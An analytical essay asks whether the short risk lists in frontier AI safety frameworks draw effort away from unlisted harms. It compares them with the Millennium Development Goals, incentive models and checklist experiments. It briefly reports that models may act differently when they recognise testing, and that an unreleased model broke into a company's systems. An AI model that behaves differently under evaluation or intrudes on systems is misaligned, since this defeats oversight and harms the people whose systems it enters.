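# Do the risk lists in frontier AI safety frameworks crowd out harms they leave off?

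## What the goals and the safety frameworks are, and what crowding out means

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. Most frameworks name only a few risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. A listed risk is one that a framework names and gives its own tests or thresholds. An unlisted harm is one that a framework does not name, even if another company policy covers it. In most frameworks, the creation of sexual images of people without their consent is an unlisted harm.

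Developers have limited staff, time and computing power. If they spend these on tests for the listed risks, an unlisted harm may go untested until it has hurt someone. Critics of the United Nations' development goals made much the same complaint before any AI company had a framework. They argued that a short list of priorities draws resources away from whatever it omits. The goals are a useful comparison because they ran for fifteen years and left extensive data on aid and public services.

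### From a donors' list to the global goals

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) were eight goals, most with a deadline of 2015, on matters such as poverty, schooling, child deaths and disease. They started with donors. In May 1996 aid ministers and agency heads from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the OECD's *Shaping the 21st Century* (1996). Governments had already agreed many targets at international conferences, and the ministers proposed to pick out "a limited number of indicators of success". Their targets were to halve extreme poverty, put every child through primary school, cut deaths of young children by two thirds and of mothers by three quarters, close the gap between girls and boys in school, give everyone access to reproductive health services, and have every country carry out a sustainable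 development strategy. They also promised to work on democratic government, human rights and the rule of law, but set no number or date for any of these.

At the United Nations Millennium Summit in September 2000, heads of state adopted the Millennium Declaration, a much broader text than the goals later drawn from it. *The MDG Story* (Vandemoortele, 2011) is an insider's account of what followed. Attention to the Declaration was fading within months. Early in 2001 Vandemoortele, then a UN official, and Michael Doyle, an adviser to the UN Secretary-General, set up a group of experts to rescue its main targets by putting them in a separate list. The group drew on UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD's aid committee. After about six months it had eight goals, eighteen targets and forty-eight indicators, which are the statistics used to judge progress.

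With some exceptions, the group chose only targets that had an agreed indicator and robust data. According to Vandemoortele, that is why the quality of education, the affordability of water, good governance, and civil and political rights were left off the list, although the Declaration covers them. This practical rule let the group omit them without deciding that they mattered less.

Accounts differ on where the goals came from. The OECD has written that the UN based them largely on the OECD's 1996 list. Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education*, call the two lists very nearly identical and note that aid recipients had little say in the original. Vandemoortele replies that the group copied its targets word for word from the Declaration, and kept any reference to the OECD out of the name because developing countries would have rejected it. Both accounts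 can be largely right, since the OECD had taken most of its targets from UN conferences. One difference is that the 1996 list had a target for reproductive health services and the 2001 list did not, because, as Vandemoortele points out, the Declaration never mentions the subject.

Primary schooling shows how a goal breaks down into something that a statistician can count. In the annex to its 2001 plan for carrying out the Declaration, the United Nations gave Goal 2 as universal primary education. The target under it was that by 2015 all children, boys and girls alike, would be able to complete primary school. Three indicators measured progress:

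- the net enrolment ratio, which is the share of primary-age children who are enrolled
- the share of pupils starting grade 1 who reach grade 5
- the literacy rate among people aged 15 to 24

Each step down leaves something out. A government can raise the enrolment ratio by filling classrooms in which children learn very little, and only the literacy rate, which changes years later, would reveal this. Secondary schooling had no enrolment target, which is why Bisbee and colleagues use it as their example of an unlisted service, although Goal 3, on gender equality, did include the ratio of girls to boys in secondary school. A country could do well on that ratio with hardly any secondary pupils, as long as about half were girls.

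The 2001 annex also contains both sides of the disagreement that critics and defenders of the goals have had ever since. In adjacent paragraphs, UN officials wrote that the list "does not undercut in any way" the other goals that governments had agreed, and that goals should be few to focus national and international priorities. It is hard to do both, because unless total effort grows, any effort that moves toward the eight goals is taken from other work.

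In 2015 all 193 UN member states adopted a successor, the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), with 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030. These included some of what the earlier list had left out. Goal 4, as worded in the United Nations' *Transforming our world*, covers "inclusive and equitable quality education" and lifelong learning, whereas the earlier education goal stopped at primary school. The number of indicators also grew, and the United Nations' *SDG Indicators* page now lists 234 different ones. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), by the UN's expert group on these statistics, the IAEG-SDGs, says that having so many targets risked diluting attention, and estimates that only about 30 per cent of them specify a quantity to reach. An issue can therefore be on the list without a figure for judging whether a government has acted on it.

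### How a safety framework works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out common practice, though companies differ in the details. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

1. **Name a risk.** The developer picks a domain, such as biological weapons, generally reserving the list for harms that would be severe, large in scale and hard to reverse.
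2. **Write a threat model.** This is a described path from a model's ability to a specific harm: who the attacker is, which tasks they cannot manage alone, and which of those the model could do for them. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, say a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could contribute. Or they start from something the model can do and ask how people might misuse it. Helping a barely trained person make a known chemical weapon and helping an expert design a new biological one are separate paths.
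3. **Set a capability threshold.** The developer decides what level of ability would open the path. Meta's example for a biological weapons scenario is "PhD level proficiency in biology".
4. **Test the model.** Testers use question sets and practical tasks, and they also use red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.
5. **Add safeguards, or hold the model back.** If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds protections and then makes another judgement, about whether the risk that remains is acceptable. If it is not, the developer restricts or delays release, or pauses development.

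Bengio and colleagues call steps of this kind "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens security, limits how it deploys the model and monitors use in real time. In 2025 several developers acted on such commitments, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution because they had seen early warning signs or could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. Testing is the least reliable step, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then behave differently, and a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

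The sequence also explains why a place on the list could matter so much. If a framework does not name a risk, nobody writes a threat model for it, so there is no threshold, and no test result can hold up a release under the framework. Developers do have other ways to handle unlisted risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many have separate policies for a much broader range of risks, and some study how customers use released models to spot dangers they had not foreseen. Developers can also add a risk when they revise a framework. The existence of these options does not show whether they have nearly as much influence inside a company as the framework's list.

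The first frameworks date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The research organisation METR published an introduction to the idea around the same time. The frameworks spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated theirs in 2025.

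By then, laws were starting to cover the frameworks. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and puts duties on developers whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies had signed by the end of 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory with such a model must write a Safety and Security Framework, review it at least once a year and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also draw up an inventory of possible risks rather than just work through those the Code names. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 also sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and for reporting incidents.

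The goals and the frameworks create different incentives, which limits how far one can serve as evidence about the other. A government wants to raise enrolment and can claim credit or aid for doing so. A capability threshold works more like a tripwire, and a company gains nothing under its framework when a model crosses it. Companies therefore have less incentive to chase a number. In both cases, though, resources are limited and outsiders judge those who signed up against a public list.

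### Four things that are easy to confuse

People arguing about short lists often conflate four claims: that a list omits something, that the omitted thing has lost share, that the list has crowded it out, and that it deserved a lower rank anyway.

Anyone can check what a document omits by reading it, but an omission does not show how much money or effort the omitted subject receives. The MDGs had no target for roads, yet Vandemoortele observes that advocates of infrastructure could use the goals to argue for it, because everyone understands that meeting the goals requires roads, schools and hospitals. Similarly, a company whose framework does not mention non-consensual sexual imagery may have a team working to block it.

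Loss of share means that an unlisted harm gets a smaller part of the total, though the amount it gets may still grow.

Crowding out means that an unlisted matter gets less money, effort or attention than it would have had without the list. This can happen through substitution, when people with limited resources move effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one. The hypothetical budget below shows how much crowding out can differ from a loss of share.

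| Situation | Total budget | Spent on the unlisted matter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After the list | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Same year without a list, if the list attracted new money | 140 | 56 | 40% |
| Same year without a list, if the money was coming anyway | 200 | 80 | 40% |

In both cases, the unlisted matter's share falls from 40 to 30 per cent, but it gets more money than before. If the list brought in the new money, the unlisted matter gets 4 more than it would have without the list, so there is no crowding out. If the money was coming anyway, it gets 20 less. In general, if *B*₁ and *s*₁ are the total budget and the unlisted share with the list, and *B*₀ and *s*₀ are the same quantities without it, crowding out has happened when *s*₁*B*₁ < *s*₀*B*₀. A list can therefore cut the unlisted share sharply without reducing the amount the unlisted matter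 gets, as long as it enlarges the total by at least a factor of *s*₀/*s*₁, here 1.33.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that a list hasn't crowded out a harm just because a company spends more on that harm each year. The list has crowded it out if public complaints would have made the spending rise twice as fast had the company had no list to point to.

Even real crowding out may be the right decision. Bisbee and colleagues note that without outside pressure, a government may spend on the services that a narrow elite values most, so a shift toward primary schools could leave the population better off. They add that when more children finish primary school, more can go on to secondary. A company that moves testers from a minor harm to biological weapons may also be choosing well. But we can call the lower rank justified only if someone has compared the two harms by severity, by what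 extra effort would achieve, and by who else is dealing with them. The quality of education was left off the MDGs because the data were poor, without any such comparison.

Of the four claims, critics of short lists most need to establish crowding out. That requires a comparison with a world that had no list, which nobody can observe. Vandemoortele acknowledges this problem for the MDGs, arguing that their impact was positive but that nobody can measure it precisely. Comparing the years before and after a list is a poor substitute. Official aid, for example, had been falling since the early 1990s, and according to the OECD the fall lasted until 1997. The MDGs could not have ended it, because the Millennium Declaration came three years later, though the donors' list of 1996 might have helped.

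Researchers can do better by comparing listed services with unlisted ones, or places where a list should have had a strong effect with places where it should have had a weak one. Bisbee and colleagues do both. They track primary and secondary enrolment across 114 countries, expecting substitution to be greatest where governments are least accountable to their citizens. Such comparisons are much harder for AI frameworks. The oldest framework is three years old, models have become much more capable since then, and companies publish little about how they carry out their frameworks. A developer that never wrote a framework is also likely to differ from Anthropic or OpenAI in many other ways.

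## The argument that short lists draw effort away from what they omit

A short list does not necessarily do damage, so anyone who blames one for the neglect of other harms has to explain how it changes what people do. For a government or a company, the argument has five premises.

1. The organisation has limited money, staff and attention.
2. Work on a listed item brings a reward, or protects the organisation from criticism.
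3. Equally useful work on an unlisted item brings less of either.
4. Doing more for the listed item makes it harder to do as much for the unlisted one, usually because both need the same people.
5. The list does not attract enough new resources to make up the difference.

If all five hold, the list crowds out the unlisted item even if nobody acts in bad faith. A safety team may believe that an unlisted harm is serious and still put off work on it until a quiet week, because the tests that the published framework requires have a deadline.

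Lists vary in how much reward or scrutiny they bring. Bisbee and colleagues, drawing on the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, argue that international standards put the most pressure on governments when respected bodies monitor them regularly, compare countries in numbers and publicise the results. The MDGs had all of this. Donors could withhold aid from a government that fell behind, its citizens could punish it, and its leaders could come to define success by the targets. Bisbee and colleagues cite research by Alice Evans on Zambia, where the maternal health goal affected policy mainly by changing the norms of the country's elite. So the reward can be reputation or self-respect rather than money. For AI companies, any pull toward the listed risks has to come largely from regulators, journalists, customers and staff who check whether a company did what it said it would.

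### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

The standard economic account of why rewarding some tasks draws effort away from others is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its opening example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing. The opponents thought a flat salary would be better than a bonus for the measurable part of the job.

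Either side can be right in this model, depending on the conditions. Suppose a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Let *t*₁ be effort on the measured task and *t*₂ effort on the unmeasured one. The worker's cost of effort is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount *α* for each unit of measured work. The worker increases *t*₁ until the cost of another unit equals *α*. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a point, so the worker also does some unmeasured work for no extra pay, stopping when any more would be a burden. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the rates at which *C* changes with *t*₁ and *t*₂, the worker's choices satisfy *C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0.

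What a higher bonus does to the unmeasured task depends on *C*₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. Differentiating the two conditions gives

d*t*₂/d*α* = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²).

The denominator is positive because the model assumes that each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. The dispute about teachers' pay is about the sign and size of *C*₁₂. If the tasks compete for the same hours and energy, *C*₁₂ is positive and a higher bonus reduces the unmeasured work. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the same bonus increases work on both.

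A sensible employer would allow for this effect when setting the bonus. If a little more measured work is worth *V*₁ to the employer and a little more unmeasured work is worth *V*₂, the best bonus is *V*₁ − *V*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂), scaled down because noisy measurement makes the worker's pay risky. The subtracted term is the value of the unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. When that loss is larger than *V*₁, the employer does better to pay no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

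Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which a homeowner wants a builder to work carefully and finish on time, but can measure only the timing. A job done with no care is worthless, and the builder can shift effort freely between care and speed. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put no effort into care, so the homeowner should offer a flat fee. They suggest this is why such bonuses are uncommon in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

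This result raises a concern about the MDGs, which left out the quality of education because good data were lacking. When two tasks compete for effort and one is important but can't be measured, there is reason to put less pressure on the measurable one. Schools in the United States provide some evidence that measuring one task draws effort away from another. According to a study by Fuller and Ladd that Bisbee and colleagues cite, elementary schools responded to the No Child Left Behind law by moving better teachers from the early grades, which the law did not assess, to the later grades, which it did.

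### How large the shift can be

A small example puts numbers on the argument. A team divides a budget *B* between listed work *a* and unlisted work *b*. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, and being on the list adds a weight *w* to the listed work, standing for the reward or scrutiny that the list brings. The team chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

(1 + *w*)√*a* + √*b*, with *a* + *b* = *B*.

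At the best split, moving a little budget either way gains nothing, so (1 + *w*)/√*a* = 1/√*b*, which gives *a*/*b* = (1 + *w*)². Because the ratio grows with the square of 1 + *w*, a moderate incentive produces a large shift.

| Extra weight on listed work (*w*) | Listed work, *B* = 10 | Unlisted work, *B* = 10 | Budget needed to bring unlisted work back to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
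| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 50 |

When the list doubles the weight on listed work (*w* = 1), spending on unlisted work falls from 5 to 2. The budget would have to reach 25 to bring that spending back to 5, with the other 20 going to listed work. If the list doubled the budget to 20, the team would still spend only 4 on the unlisted harm.

The overall loss in this example may be small. If the two kinds of work matter equally, their combined value is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, at the even split, and √8 + √2, or about 4.24, after the shift. Unlisted work loses 60 per cent of its budget, but the team's total output falls by only about 5 per cent because the extra listed work is useful too. If the listed work really is worth twice as much, 8 and 2 is the correct split, and the list has merely led the team to it. The loss is much worse when the unlisted work is essential,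 as care was for the homeowner. Using square roots also excludes harms that need some minimum effort before anyone makes progress on them, so that 2 units achieve nothing.

### A government with a schooling target

Bisbee and colleagues built a model specifically for the MDGs. A leader has a budget to spend on primary schooling *p*, on secondary and higher schooling *h*, and on private payments to the supporters who keep the leader in office. The leader keeps the rest. A challenger offers a rival package, and the leader must give supporters enough to keep them from defecting. The model represents accountability as the share of people whose support the leader needs, which is at most one half. This share is small in a closed autocracy and larger in a democracy with open government.

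The goals enter as a prize. If primary schooling reaches a target *p̄*, the leader gets a reward *β*, which could be aid or prestige. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the leader already provides *p̄* or more, nothing changes.
- If the target is above the current level but within reach, the leader raises primary schooling to exactly *p̄*.
- If the target is so high that the reward does not cover the cost of reaching it and staying in office, the leader ignores it.

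Whenever primary schooling rises, secondary schooling falls. The reason differs from the one in the teacher example, since the leader has money to spare. More primary schooling makes supporters more content than they need to be to stay loyal, so the leader can save money by cutting something else without losing them.

A simpler version without the private payments shows this. Suppose supporters stay loyal as long as √*p* + √*h* is at least 6, where *p* is spending on primary schooling and *h* is spending on secondary schooling. The cheapest way to keep them is to spend 9 on each, for a total of 18. Now donors offer a reward for spending 16 on primary schooling. That gives supporters 4 of the 6 they require, so the leader can cut secondary spending from 9 to 4. Total spending on schools rises to 20, and the leader agrees if the reward is worth at least 2. With a reward of 5, the leader would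 accept any target up to about 21 and ignore a higher one.

Here secondary schools lose more than half of their money even though the country is spending more on education. A larger reward would not help them, because the leader would keep it. A larger public budget would help, because the challenger could then promise more and the leader would have to match that promise.

In the model, accountable governments respond less to the target for primary schooling because they start closer to it, and many have already met it. Above some level of accountability, governments do not cut secondary schooling. Below that level, the cuts need not grow steadily as accountability falls, because the least accountable governments have further to go on primary schooling but also have little secondary schooling left to cut. Bisbee and colleagues collected enrolment data that broadly fit these predictions, but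 they make no causal claim.

The company equivalent would be a developer that earns the trust of the people watching it by working hard on the listed risks, and then finds it can do less about other harms without losing that trust. This possibility is more worrying than a staff shortage, because hiring more people would not fix it.

### Overlooking what a list leaves out

In both models, people know about the unlisted work and choose to do less of it. A list might also make people forget that the other work exists, even when no reward is involved. Psychologists have tested this with fault trees, the branching diagrams engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail.

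The best-known experiments are in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Those with a pruned tree would have moved the missing branches' share into "other" if they had noticed what was missing.

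Participants moved only a fraction of the missing share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages for the students and for a later group of car mechanics with about 15 years' experience. The last column is the fraction moved.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
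|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown. Students who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower overall estimates of how often cars fail to start. If the same happens with lists of AI risks, a short list could make AI as a whole look safer and so weaken the case for a bigger safety budget.

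Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, but their own figures suggest a larger difference between the groups. The mechanics noticed about two and a half times as much of what was missing from the same tree, though the size of that gap is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. A later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

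Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, attributed the bias mainly to what comes to mind easily, and partly to ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. They also tested whether people had reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, and could trace none of the effect to that assumption. So the effect has held up under further testing, though better labels would remove some of it.

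Auditors provide a more realistic case, because they use checklists of warning signs to judge how likely it is that a client has committed fraud. *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* (Wood) describes a 1989 experiment by Pincus in which a questionnaire about warning signs made no significant difference to auditors' risk ratings when the client was honest. When the client was fraudulent, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real case that had led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and those with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower. Auditors who started from a standard audit programme designed less effective tests for fraud than those who started without one, and were no more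 willing to consult a fraud specialist.

These results fit the idea that a checklist narrows attention, but they do not establish it. Pincus could only conjecture that the auditors with a questionnaire had considered fewer relevant clues. Wood proposes another explanation, that auditors with a checklist look for matches to it and are reassured by anything that doesn't match, even if it has no bearing on fraud. In Wood's experiment with 140 auditors from four large firms, irrelevant facts about the client lowered the fraud ratings of checklist users more than those of other auditors. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, reviewed this literature and argued that critics had drawn too broad a conclusion from it. They point out that some of the criticism concerns generic checklists whose users weigh up the answers by judgement. They expect better results when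 auditors tailor the list to the client and use a formal rule to combine the answers.

These experiments differ somewhat from a company's safety work. The students and mechanics estimated percentages on paper, and nobody observed how they would have spent a budget. They also had no part in drawing up the tree, whereas the people who write a safety framework have usually discussed what to leave out. The experiments are a better guide to people who are given a finished list, such as new staff, journalists and legislators.

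People also neglect some harms when no list is involved. In other studies that Slovic and colleagues report, people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. They judged homicide about as common as fatal stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many people. A harm that builds up slowly or affects one person at a time might therefore get little attention with or without a framework, and the same bias could explain why a framework's list omits it.

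### Where the argument can break down

Work on one task may help another. Primary schools supply secondary schools with pupils, and Bisbee and colleagues accept that a push for primary schooling draws effort away from secondary schooling only if such links are not too strong. Their formal model leaves these links out, so primary schooling neither lowers the cost of secondary schooling nor makes it more valuable. The result that secondary schooling always falls when primary rises therefore depends on an assumption that is doubtful for both schools and AI. A company that builds a system to detect requests about biological weapons could adapt it to other harms, and better security protects against many kinds of misuse. But with a fixed budget, moving effort from an unlisted harm to a listed one weakens protection against the unlisted harm unless the moved effort reduces that harm as much as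 direct work would have. Effort spent on shared tools may do so, but effort spent on an expert's knowledge of pathogens almost certainly does not.

The list may also bring in money, but in the worked example the budget has to grow to two and a half times its size to offset a doubling of the weight on listed work. A weaker pull, such as *w* = 0.5, would need growth of only 62.5 per cent, which is quite possible in a young field that is expanding fast. The growth counts only if the list caused it and the money can be spent on work the list omits. For example, aid that donors reserve for primary schools does nothing for secondary schools unless it frees up other funds.

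Companies often face outside pressure to do unlisted work, too. In the worked example, suppose that lawsuits, press coverage or angry customers add a weight *v* to the unlisted work. The ratio *a*/*b* becomes ((1 + *w*)/(1 + *v*))², and when *v* equals *w*, effort is again split 5 and 5. Similarly, in the schooling model, a leader who depends on more voters has less freedom to cut what they value. The argument is therefore strongest for harms whose victims are few, scattered or unaware of the cause, and weakest for harms that lead to public scandals.

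A company can also protect work on unlisted harms through how it organises its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a bonus for the first does not affect the hours spent on the second. A company with a separate team for unlisted harms divides the work in a similar way. But managers still split the budget between the teams, and the list may influence how they do so.

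A list may draw effort only up to a point. The leader in the schooling model raises primary schooling to the target and then stops, because exceeding it brings no reward. Similarly, a framework that requires a certain set of tests could leave staff free for other work once they have run them. How much time they have for that work depends on how often new models arrive and how much testing each one needs.

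Making the list less precise would also reduce how much effort it draws away from what it omits. Bisbee and colleagues point out that exact, numerical targets for specific services made the MDGs useful for holding governments to account, but also made them easy to game. Vaguer goals should cause less substitution, but they are also less likely to change what governments do at all.

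## The argument for keeping the list short

People who defend short lists usually agree with critics that a list draws effort toward the risks it includes, since that is its purpose. But critics assume the effort would otherwise have gone to other worthy causes, while defenders suspect that much of it would have had no particular focus or, inside a company, would have gone to the next product.

### Keeping promises from being forgotten

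In the annex that introduced the MDGs in 2001, United Nations officials wrote that goals should be few, stay the same and make sense to a broad audience. They argued that clear, stable numbers could trigger action and attract new allies. Stability matters because nobody can hold a government to a fifteen-year target that changes every two years.

Vandemoortele argues that the Millennium Development Goals rescued the Millennium Declaration, which people were already forgetting, as they soon forget what world summits declare. On this account, leaving the quality of education off the list did it very little harm, because a forgotten declaration would not have helped it either. This is a good argument about political promises but a weaker one about existing budgets, since governments and donors were already paying for teachers and textbooks before the Declaration, and a list could draw that money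 away.

Advocates of omitted subjects often asked for a longer "MDG-plus" list. Vandemoortele calls this self-defeating because the goals were meant for politicians, preachers, teachers and journalists, who would stop following a list that tried to cover everything. Development specialists didn't need the goals, because they already had policy models and human rights conventions. Specialists who complain that the list is incomplete therefore mistake a tool of public persuasion for a work plan.

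But many people did use the list as a plan of work. Vandemoortele complains that donors treated the goals as identical targets for every country, and that discussion stayed centred on money even though the list was designed to widen the idea of poverty beyond income. The defence works only if readers understand that a short list is a selection, and by Vandemoortele's own account many did not.

A similar argument for AI companies appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will act as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to staff because it requires cooperation across several parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities. If so, work on the listed risks competes for staff mainly with product development, and safety staff can cite a published goal when they ask for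 more people. Moving people from product teams would not reduce work on unlisted harms, but moving them from the team that works on, say, suicide and self-harm would.

### Why a few risks get special treatment

The Frontier Model Forum argues that ordinary risk management is inadequate for some dangers, and that frameworks exist to add another layer of scrutiny for these. It gives four features that make a risk suitable:

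- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- **Severity and scale:** the harm could injure many people or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, with little warning beforehand.

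Together these describe cases in which a company cannot wait until after release to find and fix problems. It has to look for the danger in advance and be willing to hold the model back. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree about such dangers, whereas views of other AI harms can vary by culture. It is easier for countries to agree that a model should not help make nerve gas than to agree on which political messages are manipulative.

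Other fields also reserve exceptional precautions for exceptional risks. The Forum's examples include nuclear energy, finance and the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly describes its framework as a way to address risks in proportion to their severity.

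Special treatment delays work and uses computing power, which is a practical reason to limit it. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. At the "high" threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must stop developing the model until it has specified them. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra, suspended about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory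 for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing power.

No company would respond to fifty different harms as strongly as OpenAI's framework requires. If a framework covered that many, managers would probably weaken the required response until they found it acceptable. But with a short list, unlisted harms can't trigger a response as strong as OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also makes an argument about expertise, that close attention to a few risks is a better way to develop strong safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. Suppose a company has 20 testers and needs at least five on a risk to learn anything useful about it. The company can test properly for four risks, but if it splits the testers evenly across ten, each risk gets two and the company learns nothing useful about any of them.

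The earlier budget example left out minimums of this kind, which probably vary by harm. Testing for help with biological weapons requires scarce specialists and sometimes laboratory work, so its minimum is plausibly high. But a small team could learn a good deal about whether a chatbot encourages users' delusions by reading conversations and running simulated ones. The argument about spreading people thin gives little reason to leave a harm off the list if starting to investigate it takes few resources.

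Anthropic expects some of the safeguards it builds for its priority risks to work against other risks. It also says catastrophic risks are not the only important ones. Its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, and the *Risk Report* mentions work on child safety, political bias, self-harm, delusions and the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic leaves other harms out of its scaling policy for the sake of focus. It also writes that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", but that remark is about regulatory requirements, which it handles in separate documents.

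To choose its priorities, Anthropic looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability. By that measure, a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Anthropic also asks whether AI adds something that other technologies do not, whether the scenario makes sense in light of history, whether work on it would help with other threats, and whether there would be early warning signs. These considerations produce a ranking in which a high score on one can offset a low score on another, whereas OpenAI's method is stricter.

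### Two harms and OpenAI's five tests

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk passes all of these tests:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
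4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

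Two harms show how the tests work. In one, a person with basic scientific training uses a model to make and release a known biological weapon. In the other, cheap AI-written articles, faked images and automated accounts gradually lead people to distrust everything they read, and after ten years many no longer believe accurate news, health advice or election results. OpenAI has not published an assessment of the second harm in this form, so the results below reflect one reading of its criteria.

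| Test | Biological weapon | Slow loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes: the model supplies knowledge the attacker lacks | Passes, though the path has many steps |
| Measurable | Passes: testers can check the model's help at each stage | Probably fails: a model's persuasiveness is a poor guide to trust across a country |
| Severe | Passes: thousands could die | Unclear: deaths and losses would be indirect |
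| Net new | Passes if the attacker could not have managed with 2021 tools | Unclear: propaganda is old, but the scale and cost may be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes: an outbreak may be impossible to contain | Fails unless nothing could restore trust |

Biological weapons fit the tests well. OpenAI divides making one into five stages, from idea to release, and checks whether a model can provide critical information at each, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, so it isn't strictly instantaneous, but it can pass the last test because society may have no adequate way to stop it.

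The loss of trust is harder to judge. It could meet the severity test if, for example, thousands of people died in an epidemic after ignoring sound medical advice. But investigators would struggle to say how many would have listened without AI. A country could also lose the ability to settle elections peacefully long before anyone could count the deaths or the cost. Whether the harm passes the net-new test depends on how narrowly someone describes it. A description as broad as "people spread lies" fails, while "one person can run a convincing campaign in forty languages for a few hundred dollars" might pass.

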